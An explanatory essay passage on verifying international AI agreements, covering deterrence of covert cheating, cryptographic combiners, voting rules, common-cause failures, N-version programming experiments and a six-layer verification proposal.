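The design does not have to be perfect if getting caught would cost the prover enough. Cankaya takes this argument from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied "covert adversaries", meaning attackers who want to cheat without anyone finding out. In Cankaya's summary, cheating does not pay when

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

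In the running example, sampling catches at least one of 100 false segments about 95% of the time, so the loss from getting caught only has to be slightly larger than the gain. With ten false segments, the chance of detection is 26%, so the loss would have to be almost four times the gain.

A covert attacker has to avoid detection on every attempt, while one who doesn't mind discovery can fail a hundred times and try again. Suppose there are three weak, independent checks that would each miss an attempt 90% of the time. One attempt gets past all three 73% of the time, but ten attempts all get past them only 4% of the time. Cankaya concedes that a state could practise on a secret copy of the system and use only its most reliable attacks, but it would still have to beat every layer at once on each attempt.

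This argument works when each attempt adds a new risk of detection, as it does with random audits or a device that inspectors might find. It is much weaker against an attack that leaves no trace. A prover that has obtained a vendor's certificate key can forge 10,000 signatures with no more risk than forging one. The prover also doesn't have to beat every layer unless the layers all check the same thing. If each layer covers a different part of the claim, the prover can attack only the weakest one.

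Deterrence is weaker still when the prover can plausibly deny fraud, because a hash mismatch doesn't show whether the cause was fraud, a software fault or a cosmic ray. If the prover could explain away half of the alarms, the ten-segment fraud would be worthwhile unless the loss from getting caught were nearly eight times the gain. Treating every alarm as fraud would be no better, since false accusations would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system in advance to learn which false alarms are common, and to agree on stages of increasing disclosure that would eventually establish the cause of an alarm.

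### Combiners and voting rules

The dual signature is a combiner, a way of joining two cryptographic schemes so that the result is secure if either of them is. Hash functions can also be combined. If each log entry contained both a SHA-256 hash and a SHA-3 hash of the same record, a prover swapping the record would need two inputs that collide under both functions. H would then hold for log entries if either family were sound. Recomputing both hashes in the succinct arguments would take more work, and the chips would still measure their software with whichever function the vendor had built in.

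A combiner that protects one party can expose the other. Suppose the prover commits to its data with two different schemes and publishes both commitments. The prover would have to break both schemes to change the data later, but the verifier would have to break only one to read it.

The prover can reverse this with a mask, a random string as long as the data. It adds the mask to the data bit by bit, then commits to the mask with one scheme and to the masked data with the other. The verifier now has to break both schemes to learn the data, but the prover can change the data by breaking either. A designer has to choose whether the second scheme helps keep the data secret from the verifier or helps stop the prover from changing it.

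Duplicating whole systems involves the same tradeoff, as the example of two chip vendors showed, but a majority vote changes the balance. The table assumes that each system has a 5% chance of each problem, that all failures are independent, and that every system handles the secret data.

| Rule for accepting a claim | False claim passes | Honest claim fails | Secret data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
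| One system | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Both of two must accept | 0.25% | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| Two of three must accept | 0.73% | 0.73% | 14.3% |
| All three must accept | 0.01% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

Two-out-of-three voting is a poor rule for a state guarding its model weights, because using three computers instead of one nearly triples the risk of a leak. It works well in aircraft, where engineers want the right answer without interruption and have nothing to hide from the computers.

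### When failures share a cause

The 0.25% in the table is 5% times 5%, which is correct only if the two systems fail independently. Safety engineers often allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each system's failures come from a cause that breaks all the systems at once, while the rest are independent. If β is 10%, the shared cause occurs 0.5% of the time, and each system also fails separately 4.5% of the time. The chance that both fail is

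0.5% + (4.5% × 4.5%) ≈ 0.7%

This is almost three times the figure for independent systems.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two systems both fail | Three systems all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.30% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 50% | 2.56% | 2.50% |

If a tenth of failures are shared, adding a third system reduces the risk only from 0.70% to 0.51%, and adding more can't bring it below 0.5%. Removing the shared cause would reduce the risk more than adding a dozen systems would.

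Common causes matter even more when the individual systems are reliable. If each system fails 0.1% of the time, two independent ones fail together once in a million. If a tenth of their failures are shared, they fail together about once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Designers who multiply the two probabilities therefore underestimate the risk by the largest factor when their estimate is lowest.

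### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The verifier's own program is an obvious candidate for duplication, since one error in it can make it accept any claim (S3). In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system compares the results. The approach is appealing because duplication works in hardware, where spare parts that wear out at different times make a machine much more reliable. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the report of a NASA-led study, points out that this reasoning does not carry over directly to software, which fails because of design mistakes.

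In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at two universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random test cases before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

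Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if their failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two cases. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

In their published counts, an average program failed on about 700 of the million cases, and an average pair failed together on about 13. Adding a second program therefore made failure about 54 times less likely. If the programs had failed independently, a second one would have made failure about 1,900 times less likely. In the beta-factor model, a shared fraction of only about 2% was enough to lose most of the expected benefit.

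Some programmers made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Every joint failure that Knight and Leveson examined in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher could not explain the pattern.

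Supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes Algirdas Avizienis and three of his former students, who argued that the programming process had been casual, the tests too few and the task too small. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the experiment began. They also cited their own study, in which six teams each wrote a flight-control program and identical faults were rare.

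Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' earlier experiments for which rates were available, and that the flight-control study had not tested independence. That study had counted identical faults, but two programs with different faults can still fail on the same difficult input. The strongest evidence on their side is the NASA-led study, whose results were also inconsistent with independence. Its participants wrote 20 programs at four universities, using a method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part.

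Another objection is weaker for a treaty verifier than for an aircraft. One critic argued that two failing programs do harm only if they give the same wrong answer, because otherwise the system detects the disagreement. But a program that outputs only "accept" or "reject" has just one possible wrong answer for any given claim, so any two that fail on the same false claim agree.

Knight and Leveson concluded that the reliability of N-version programming may fall short of predictions that assume independence, not that the technique is useless. Butler and Finelli go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the reliability life-critical systems need. To be 95% confident that two programs fail together on fewer than one input in a billion, a tester would need about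 three billion inputs without a joint failure.

Verification poses a further problem because the prover chooses the evidence. Random testing might show that two checking programs fail together on 13 inputs in a million, but a prover needs to find only one such input. It can search for one in private if it has copies of both programs.

Cheap AI-written code has made N-version programming attractive again. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that the main obstacle used to be cost, since N programs cost about N times as much to write. But one AI model may well repeat the same mistakes in every version it writes, and different models may share mistakes because they were trained on much of the same code. All the versions also depend on the specification. If it omits the requirement that there be as many proofs as selected segments, every program that follows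 it will accept an empty list of proofs.

A verifier should still have a second program, since even a 54-fold improvement is worthwhile. The verifier would gain more by having different people write a separate specification from the treaty text, and by running both programs on deliberately faulty evidence before the agreement takes effect. Each disagreement between the programs would reveal a mistake to fix.

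### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that states could build six "largely independent" layers of verification:

- security features in the AI chips
- network taps
- analog sensors, such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The word "layer" has a different meaning here. Each of these six is supposed to be able to verify compliance by itself, whereas each layer in the running example does part of the work. To verify compliance by itself, a layer has to establish that the prover describes its declared computing accurately, that the declared computing obeys the rules, that known data centres do nothing undeclared, and that there are no hidden data centres.

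Baker and colleagues support the claim that the layers are independent mainly by grouping methods with similar assumptions and tradeoffs into the same layer, so that each layer has its own weaknesses. A flaw in a chip's security features, for example, does not stop an engineer from reporting a violation. The layers can also strengthen one another. A state that wanted to tamper with its chips would need people to find the flaw and alter the hardware, and any of them might reveal it.

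Grouping methods by their assumptions confines many shared assumptions to a single layer, but different layers may still have some in common. Baker and colleagues describe several causes that would each weaken more than one layer, and their designs imply others.

| Possible common cause | Layers it would weaken |
|---|---|
| Somebody tampers with the secure computers that analyse the evidence | Taps and sensors, and chip features in some designs |
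| A prover trains models across thousands of ordinary consumer devices | Chip features, taps and sensors |
| AI does most of the work, so few people know what is happening | Whistleblowers, interviews and part of intelligence |
| The prover uses a small, loyal and closely watched team | Whistleblowers, interviews and part of intelligence |

The loss of human witnesses is the hardest of these to repair. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A conspiracy of that size is hard to keep secret. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people involved, although managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres might remain. Automation could therefore weaken three of the six layers at once.

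Layers can also interfere with each other. One of the main security features in AI chips encrypts network traffic, but network taps are useful only if the traffic is readable or the verifier's analysis computers have the key. Baker and colleagues suggest turning the encryption off in normal operation and using it for occasional tests on a small part of the hardware. Both layers could then operate, but most of the chips would run without that protection most of the time.

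The chance of missing a violation depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose each layer has a 50% chance of missing a certain violation. If all six are independent, they all miss it 1.6% of the time. If the three technical layers always fail together, and so do the three that rely on people, the figure is 25%, the same as for two independent layers. The actual degree of dependence is probably somewhere in between, and nobody has measured it.

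Six independent layers would still protect the verifier only as well as they covered the easiest way to cheat. Baker and colleagues note that a rational prover will attack whichever of the four goals the verifier is least able to check. If the layers together had a 90% chance of detecting a violation in a declared data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, the prover would build a hidden one. Adding another chip vendor, recorder or proof system at the declared site would not raise the 30%.
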